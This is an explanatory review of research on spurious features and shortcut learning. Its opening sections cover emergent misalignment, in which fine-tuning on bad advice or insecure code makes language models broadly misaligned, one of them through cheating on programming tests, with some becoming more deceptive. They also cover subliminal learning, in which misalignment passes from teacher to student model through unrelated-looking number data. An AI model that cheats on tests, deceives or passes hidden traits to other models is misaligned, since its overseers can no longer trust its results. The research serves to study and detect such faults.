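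Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by a simpler method. They subtracted a model's average activity during aligned answers from its average activity during misaligned ones to get a single direction. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several other models more aligned, even though those models had learned from different data.

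### How much the persona explains

The most detailed measurements come from Nadaf, who looked for the persona before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in the model's activity reflected only the description. Across four domains, including code and medicine, the directions of these differences overlapped far more than random ones would. He then added or removed the shared directions.

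| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model, strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

These numbers look like strong evidence for a single cause, but the removal had a side effect. The model no longer gave bad advice on the subject it was trained on either. If the removal kept the model from learning the bad advice in the first place, it is unsurprising that nothing spread to other subjects. (The measure of bad advice overlaps with the measure of misalignment, so it is hard to tell.)

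Removing the directions from a model that had already learned the bad advice avoids this problem, but it reduced misalignment by only 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The remaining misalignment could have other causes, or the removal may work less well after training.

How a direction is removed also affects the result. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a smaller model, in which subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning, instead of deleting it, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating for the subtraction.

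When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, the toxic persona feature became more active, but the model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. It did become more deceptive in other tests. The feature may therefore be an early sign of misalignment, but its activity alone does not determine what the model will do.

### One cause or several?

The steering results show that one internal change can produce many kinds of misbehaviour, but not that fine-tuning produces them all through that change. An instruction to behave badly can also cause many kinds of misbehaviour, but that doesn't mean every misaligned model received the instruction. Removing the feature from the fine-tuned model gives better evidence, because it tests whether the model's misbehaviour depends on the feature.

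Misaligned models differ in ways that suggest several causes. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on advice more often gave users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did lead to factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misaligned answers can differ markedly in how they misbehave. A shared cause could still produce these differences if it acted together with other causes, but similar rates are not evidence of a shared cause.

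Some researchers doubt that fine-tuning adds a malicious persona. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that fine-tuning only breaks the controls that developers placed on the original text predictor. If so, a model without safety training should already misbehave broadly. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment, mostly in a few narrow areas, and training on bad advice then made it broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary version. Losing safety training is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests another alternative, that the model becomes less able to keep different characters apart.

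In the most serious challenge, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that training affects answers more when the question resembles the training data, and that no general persona is needed to explain the effect. They measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the average training prompt in the original model's representation, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. For the original models, it was close to zero. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the best layer of each network, which makes the correlation look stronger than it is for single questions.

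They also compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data, using a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.77 between bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between bad medical advice and insecure code. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction increased it to 15.28%. If both directions were good estimates of one shared cause, removing either should have reduced misalignment.

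When Li and colleagues presented the same content in the form of code instead of advice, misalignment was about half as common on average. The earlier agreement between directions may therefore have come partly from the datasets all being written as advice.

Defenders of the persona account can reply that distance predicts where misalignment appears but not what form it takes. A question about boredom on a fishing trip is closer to the fish recipes than one about a road trip, but this does not explain why the answer is malicious in ways the recipes were not. A persona that becomes active only in certain contexts would explain both the location and the form of the misalignment. Li and colleagues' evidence does count against a complete switch to an evil character. When they instructed the original models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the training data.

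The disagreement is greatest over code. Nadaf found that code shares the persona directions with the other domains, but he measured this before fine-tuning, and his removal experiments used models trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues took their directions from the answers of fine-tuned models, so those directions may mix a shared persona with features of the particular data. Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that code-trained models share the cause, having found that subtracting the same features reduced misalignment in these models too. A partly shared cause is therefore well supported for models trained on bad advice and plausible for those trained on code. The differences in behaviour and the misalignment that remains after removal suggest that other causes also contribute.

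### Subliminal learning

Bad code and bad advice have something in common that a persona could represent, but Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can also spread through data that seem unrelated to it. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

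The numbers might carry an obscure association with cats that any language model could pick up, or the transfer might depend on the similarity between the two networks. Training a different student on the same numbers can distinguish these explanations. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights, which favoured the second explanation.

A toy example shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for cats is b. The teacher acquires a preference for cats by raising b to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student that starts from the same weights then trains only to match the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. The student acquires half of the teacher's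 preference without seeing any example about cats. If the student's number output depended on a and a third weight, rather than on a and b, the same training would leave its preference for cats unchanged.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the general condition. Let d be the change that turned the original model into the teacher and u the change that training makes to the student's weights. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

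‖u‖² − 2(u · d).

In the toy model, d is (0, 1) and u is (0.5, 0.5), so the change is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the student has moved closer to the teacher. A small enough step moves the student closer whenever u · d is positive, meaning that the two changes point partly in the same direction. Matching the teacher's outputs tends to produce such a step when the models start from the same weights. If they start from different weights, the same outputs may depend on different weights, so u · d is not guaranteed to be positive.

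Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of this similarity the effect requires. They used small Pythia models, some of which differ only in starting weights or in the order of training data. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many of the other students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

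| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is much stronger with one. The medians understate the contrast because they leave out students that did not exceed the controls, and such students were far more common among the mismatched pairs. The argument from shared weights does not explain the weaker transfer between different models.

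A teacher model's preference may pass to its student partly by changing which numbers the teacher favours. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher began a sequence with it. When teacher and student were the same model, these random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. The signal seems to lie partly in how often each number appears and partly in the order of the numbers, in proportions that vary between models.

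Researchers also disagree about what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student acquires a direction in its activity much like those used for steering, even when its stated preferences don't change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's weights.

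They also found transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word rather than from numbers. In that setting, sharing the teacher's starting model gave the student no consistent advantage. The student's training text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities still included one for the animal's name, and excluding animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer. Checking the text for references to the trait would have missed this source, as it would have missed the signal in the numbers.

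## How can spurious features be found from the data and from errors?

Most known spurious features are easier to recognise than the signal in those number sequences, but someone has to think to look for them. Several methods make the search more systematic using only the data and the model's outputs.

### Auditing recorded attributes

Medical datasets often record attributes of each example, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for checking which of these attributes a model could exploit. G-AUDIT is designed to run before anyone trains a model for the task, and it scores each attribute for utility and detectability.

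Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is based on mutual information,

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Take the pneumonia patients from two hospitals with rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. The uncertainty about the label is 0.286 bits, and knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.239 bits. The hospital therefore removes about 17% of the uncertainty. With equal rates at the two hospitals, it would remove none. G-AUDIT also corrects the score for chance agreement, which depends on the number of categories.

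Detectability measures how well a model could recognise the attribute from the input. Drenkow and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions on held-out examples and the true values.

An attribute can seem detectable only because the label is detectable. If malignant lesions are more common in older patients, a network can predict a patient's age partly by recognising malignancy. When the disease causes the image's appearance, G-AUDIT therefore holds the label fixed by training separate attribute networks for malignant and benign lesions. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that this approach succeeded where audits without it failed. But when the input influences the label, holding the label fixed can create a false correlation, just as hospital admission did between pneumonia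 and broken legs. G-AUDIT doesn't train separate networks in that case, so the auditor needs some idea of the direction of causation.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
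| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions score high on both measures, so they are the most likely shortcuts. Neither can make a lesion malignant, but both may indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original size from other traces. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed both attributes. The zero for skin colour shows only that skin colour does not help to predict the label in this dataset. A classifier could still work better on some skin colours than on others.

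A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an easily detected artificial mark to the images, varied how well it predicted the label, and trained a classifier at each level. They reversed the mark's relation to the label in the test images. When the mark's utility matched that of the year and the image dimensions, the classifier's score fell by about 0.2 on the scale used in the pneumonia study, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is close to a worst case, since real correlations rarely reverse completely.

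The scores do not distinguish spurious features from core ones. A white patch in the lung would score high on both, so someone with medical knowledge has to review the ranking. One attribute can also be a proxy for another. In an audit of 5,201 excerpts from medical notes, the clinical specialty predicted some kinds of stigmatising language better than the patient's race or sex did. But all the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

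G-AUDIT also misses attributes that nobody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would automatically detect shortcuts such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, but it could do so only if the records showed which patients had tubes. It scores attributes one at a time, so it misses those that predict the label only in combination. In Eisenstein's restaurant reviews with balanced negation, the verb and the adjective would each have a utility of zero, although together they determine the sentiment.

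### Testing single words

With text, nobody needs to record attributes separately, because every word can be counted. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical test for whether a word appears with one label more often than it should. If the word appears n times, a fraction p̂ of them with the label, and the expected fraction is p₀, the test calculates

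z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The researchers applied it to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset with three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Suppose 40% of a word's appearances are in examples labeled as contradictions. If the word appears 100 times, z is 1.4, which could easily be due to chance. If it appears 10,000 times, z is 14, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

SNLI contains 28,000 different words, so to avoid counting correlations that arise by chance, Gardner and colleagues divided a 1% significance level by 28,000, which requires a z-statistic of about 5. A very large number of words still passed, including "to" and "for", which predict that the second sentence in a pair neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. Earlier studies had mostly looked for the words with the strongest correlations and missed common words with weak correlations.

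The researchers explain why such correlations persist by imagining a dataset with two labels, whose writers reject a fraction r of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. The word then appears with the other label in a fraction 1/(2 − r) of the remaining cases. If r is 10%, this is 52.6%, however many examples the writers produce. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the correlation easier to detect but no weaker, so in a large dataset a word can pass the test with a correlation too weak to matter much.

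Gardner and colleagues regard every word that passes the test for correlation with the label as suspect, even "amazing" in a film review. Eisenstein objects that this treats informative words as suspect. Avoiding all such correlations would require a separate balance for each way words can affect the label, which almost never happens in real language.

He suggests combining the test with a causal question, whether replacing the word would change the correct label. It usually would for "amazing" but not for "pizza". The correlation with "pizza" is also less likely to last, since some reviewers may dislike pizza but few would use "amazing" as a criticism.

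The disagreement is partly about the task. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, and object to it only if the goal is to measure understanding. Whether the word is a core or a spurious feature can therefore depend on the goal.

The test also doesn't explain why a correlation exists. *WANLI* (2022) describes a dataset that crowdworkers produced together with the language model GPT-3. The dataset had its own suspicious words, including "second" and "was", which have no obvious connection to any label. A test of single words also cannot detect patterns such as the overlap in wording between two sentences.

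### Proposing patterns with a language model

*UNMASK*, a method by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, can find such patterns because it uses a language model to propose them. The researchers mainly tested it on MNLI, another natural language inference dataset, with two classifiers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and suggests up to five superficial patterns per batch. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o corrects it where necessary. On MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after faulty code and near-duplicates were removed.

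UNMASK next uses the labels, testing each of the 172 patterns against each of the three. Because this takes 516 tests, it applies a correction that keeps the expected share of false hits among all hits below 5%. It also requires the odds of the label to be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present as when it is absent, and repeats the test on the 30% of examples it had set aside. It then merges patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten with the highest scores.

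To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, UNMASK first examines examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. For instance, a classifier that relies on negation will too often predict "contradiction" when a sentence contains "not" but contradicts nothing. All ten patterns passed this check, but examples with negation may differ from the others in ways besides the negation.

GPT-4o therefore rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the rewritten examples without seeing the original labels. UNMASK counts the classifier as relying on the pattern if the edits lower its probability for the associated label by an average of at least three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

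| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability, points | Classifiers found to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Second sentence follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words, negative in only one sentence | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
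| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Without being given patterns to look for, UNMASK found both word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had identified by hand.

The last row does not establish whether BERT relies on this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava use it as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a classifier, but the drop of 7.4 points was almost as large as the one for negation. The test used only 27 edited examples, compared with 421 for negation, and the researchers estimate that it had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

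Some edits may remove only part of a feature. In one example, the first sentence says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the second denies it using "neither" and "no one". GPT-4o changed the denial to say that the temples "cannot" take this form, and the code accepted the edit because "cannot" isn't on its list of negation words. If the classifier responds to negation in general, such edits make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is. Edits can also exaggerate the effect of a pattern, because they often remove several patterns at once. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label.

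As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. It found words such as "brilliant" and "stupid", which correlate strongly with the label because they express the sentiment. BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test. This shows only that BERT does not depend on any one of these small groups of words, because an edit that keeps a review positive has to leave or add other praise. It does not establish their stronger conclusion that the model had learned to ignore these correlations.

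The statistical filter alone can't distinguish spurious correlations from those the task calls for. The researchers ran it on RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between responses, without testing any model. In one part of the dataset, people tended to reject responses of more than 300 words, which could teach a reward model to penalise length. In the safety part, they always preferred responses that refused a request for personal information. That correlation is even stronger, but refusing is presumably what the task calls for.

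UNMASK also misses any pattern that is hard to express as a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style. In another part of RewardBench2, none of 95 candidates survived the filter. The researchers acknowledge that this may mean that the data contain no superficial patterns, or only that the code could not express the patterns that exist.

### Worst-group accuracy

Once someone suspects that a feature is spurious, they can divide the test examples by that feature and the label, then measure accuracy in each group. On MNLI, BERT was right 84.6% of the time on average but 62.1% when the second sentence contained a negation and the correct answer was "neither".

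Groups can also help repair a model. *UNMASK* tests this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Human annotators had marked which of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, each comment mentions. Combining the identities with the two labels gives 16 groups. Without these annotations, UNMASK proposed ten patterns, including words for all the identities except male and female. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to choose balanced training examples, retrained BERT's last layer on them, and measured the results on the annotated groups. *UNMASK* also did this retraining with patterns from simpler methods.

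| Source of the patterns | Average accuracy, % | Worst-group accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.6 | 59.0 |
| Words most strongly associated with a label | 90.4 | 64.8 |
| The same words after UNMASK's statistical filter | 90.5 | 68.2 |
| Language model's proposals, unfiltered | 89.7 | 65.1 |
| UNMASK | 91.0 | 71.8 |

An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand, so the automatic patterns seem to be a good substitute for hand labels here. On natural language inference, UNMASK's advantage over the simpler methods is less certain, because those methods were trained only once and the results varied greatly between runs.

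Some of the ten patterns were relevant to the task. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, more than any other edit. Insults help make a comment toxic, so they resemble the word "not" in natural language inference. A classifier should use them but still recognise toxic comments that contain none.

Worst-group accuracy can hide a trade-off between groups. With a different repair method, UNMASK's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the unfiltered words. For all eight identities, UNMASK did better than the average of the three simpler methods on harmless comments and worse on toxic ones. The average accuracy over the 16 groups was nearly the same for every method. Whether UNMASK's result is worse therefore depends on the relative importance of wrongly flagged harmless comments and missed toxic comments.

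Worst-group accuracy is also imprecise when groups are small. BERT's worst group on MNLI contained only 87 examples, so its score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Choosing the lowest of many scores also biases the estimate downward. If a model were 80% accurate in each of 16 groups of 87 examples, its worst group would score about 72% on average, by chance alone. A group that scores badly should therefore be tested again on new examples.

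### Grouping the errors

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. Researchers can use the model's errors to find others. They represent each example as a list of numbers, with similar examples close together, and use a clustering algorithm to divide the examples into groups. Groups with unusually high error rates may share a feature that misleads the model. For the hair classifier, a successful search would find a group of blond men. Someone then has to work out what the examples have in common and check the explanation on new data.

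According to *UNMASK*, a method by Sohoni and colleagues clusters examples by the trained network's own representations, so it requires access to the model's internals. It produces numbered groups with no description of what the examples in each group have in common. Menon and Srivastava's DISCERN (2024) describes systematic errors in words, but its descriptions can't be run on new examples as code can.

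A simpler method, Just Train Twice, treats all the errors as a single group. It trains a model, collects the training examples that the model misclassifies, and trains again with more weight on them. Ravuru and Srivastava found that this raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test set for reliance on word overlap, from 52.4% to 58.2%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 72.5%. They did not use it on CivilComments, where BERT's error rate of about 3% left too few errors to learn from. A network that has memorised its training data makes no training errors, so the errors would have to come from other examples.

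Errors reveal a spurious feature only if some examples break the correlation. If a zero appeared in every picture of a car and in no others, a network that relied on the digit to recognize cars would make no mistakes that could expose this. Errors can also cluster for other reasons, such as blurred images or wrong labels.

Requiring several methods to agree can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss weak shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in the representations of medical imaging models, includes 12 detectors that its developers tested on artificial data. Three of them flagged data that contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven to agree removed these false alarms but would have missed a weak shortcut that only five detected.

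## Can looking inside a model reveal features nobody suspected?

A model's reliance on a spurious feature affects how it computes its answers, even when it makes no errors that would expose the feature. Researchers therefore also examine the computation itself, by scoring how much each part of an input affects the answer or by reading the model's internal activity.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap.

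One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the pixels so that their scores add up to it. It starts at the output and works backwards. Each neuron's share is split among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the share of neuron j and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to it. Suppose a score of 4 for "horse" comes from two neurons, A and B, which contributed 3 and 1. If A gets two thirds of its input from a tag in the corner of the picture and one third from the horse, the tag receives 2 and the horse 1. If B responds only to the horse, the horse receives 1 more, so the tag and the horse each account for half of the score.

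Other methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The two approaches can give different results. Once a score has levelled off, altering the tag slightly doesn't change it, even if removing the tag would.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied relevance propagation, which maps how much each part of an image contributes to a classifier's output, to two classifiers that recognised horses with high accuracy. The map for a neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the map for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph. Nobody had noticed this because people rarely look through all 9,963 images in the dataset.

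The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older classifier's confidence in the label "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the map, which only divides up a score by a chosen rule. Psychologists call relying on the tag in this way a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions.

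### Clustering the maps

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow and makes it easy to miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore computed a map for every image, shrank the maps to the same size and grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm. A person then inspected the groups.

The maps for the horse pictures formed four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The remaining two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position depended on the shape of the picture. If so, the method would work less well on a feature that appears in a different place each time.

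Clustering also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of the others. The filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. When they filled the borders differently, the network's output changed considerably. Nobody had planted this feature, so its discovery is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal features nobody suspected.

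A cluster can still be hard to interpret, because the method has no statistical test of whether a pattern holds across the dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes such a test, which compares how different models rank the regions of an image. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) extends the search for repeated patterns to sound. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them. The method clearly identified three of those four and raised no false alarms, but it described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. The result is encouraging, but it is based on only four shortcuts.

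### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now use the representations of a model trained without labels, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. A flaw in such a model can affect every classifier built on it.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for these flaws by explaining why a model represents two images as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the results. They then used an extension of relevance propagation to divide this total among pairs of regions, one from each image.

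PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because they contained written annotations. A classifier built on these representations had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over images with and without COVID-19. But it wrongly reported the disease in 40% of the negative images that came from the same collection as the positive ones. This rate is imprecise because the test included only 25 such images.

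Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the annotations, but the classifier could also have learned to associate one image collection with the disease, much like the pneumonia network. All the positive training images came from one collection and 94% of the negative ones from another.

The evidence is stronger for photographs of trucks, because the researchers changed the suspected feature. The maps showed that CLIP matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Adding a logo to every picture reduced the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with added logos returned to 85.0%.

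Two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, were almost unaffected by the logos. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than the data, since text in a picture often helps match the picture with a caption. However, CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of training method and data.

In pictures of people with fish, SimCLR and BarlowTwins responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. When every test picture contained a person, the accuracy of a fish classifier built on BarlowTwins fell from 83.1% to 75.6%, while that of a network trained with labels fell from 86.2% to 84.2%. Because SimCLR and BarlowTwins are trained without labels, people become a spurious feature only when someone uses the models to identify fish.

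Improving the data can also expose a shortcut. One factory inspection system looked for defects by comparing each product with pictures of flawless ones. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, the system went from missing 4% of defects to missing 26%. It had relied partly on fine-grained noise, which the better method removed. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had earlier reported reliance on the wrong features in every detector it examined, although combining several detectors reduced it.

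### Do explanations help people who don't know what to look for?

Specialists using their own methods found the source tag and the blue borders. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would help other people find a spurious feature that they had not been warned about.

The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal to one category of training images, either a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images changed its answer to that category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They could therefore compare each explanation with what the model actually relied on.

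The study covered three types of explanation. Attribution maps highlight parts of an image. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. Training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The researchers first compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity and more than 0.75 means high similarity. For dog photographs with a tag, four attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on spurious models and 0.73 to 0.81 on normal models, which ignored the tag. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a model relied on it. The scores differed more clearly for hand X-rays, where they were 0.65 to 0.81 for spurious models and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones. With a blurred background,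 no method scored above 0.35 on spurious models for any type of image.

Next, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
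|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the spurious model. Attribution maps and concept scores may still have raised some suspicion, since without a warning they lowered the median rating for the spurious model from 4 to 3 but left the normal model's at 4. Training-point rankings lowered the median for both models, which looks more like general doubt.

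Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. But someone has to choose which concepts to score, so this method is better suited to checking a suspicion than forming one. Another method, which finds concepts automatically by dividing images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to evaluate explanations when the signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective after all. Other studies have tested explanations on signals the researchers already knew. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model used a patch as a shortcut for recognising dogs, and the researchers added the patch to test pictures of ships. The more common the patch had been in training, the more the explanation maps concentrated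 on it. But a user who did not suspect the patch would have had no reason to make such pictures.

Explanations can also change in the wrong direction as a model relies more on a planted shortcut. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), one concept method's scores for the real content of an image rose sharply when the shortcut reached its maximum strength, although they should have fallen. Across the experiment on celebrity photographs, the correlation between these scores and the model's accuracy without the shortcut was −0.84, when it should have been strongly positive. On a second dataset, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

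*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 participants in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than they were with no explanation.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A blurred background has no clear location for a map to highlight. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also used to find the toxic persona feature, avoid this problem by describing a model's internal activity rather than regions of its input. They approximate the activity x as

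x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …,

where each v is the direction of one unit, each f is that unit's activity, and b is a constant. Having only a few active units at a time tends to make them easier to interpret.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to repair a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so there was no minority group that could expose a reliance on gender.

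The researchers first used gradients to estimate how much the classifier's output would change if they set each unit to zero, because testing every unit separately would have taken too long. For example, if a unit has an activity of 2 and the output rises by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in activity, setting the unit to zero should lower the output by about 0.6. A person then examined the influential units and judged which were irrelevant to the profession. Finally, the researchers set those units to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier without them.

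The table gives the results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Agreement with gender would be 50% if the predictions were unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession, % | Agreement with gender, % | Worst-group accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Gender-related units removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Units removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
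| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

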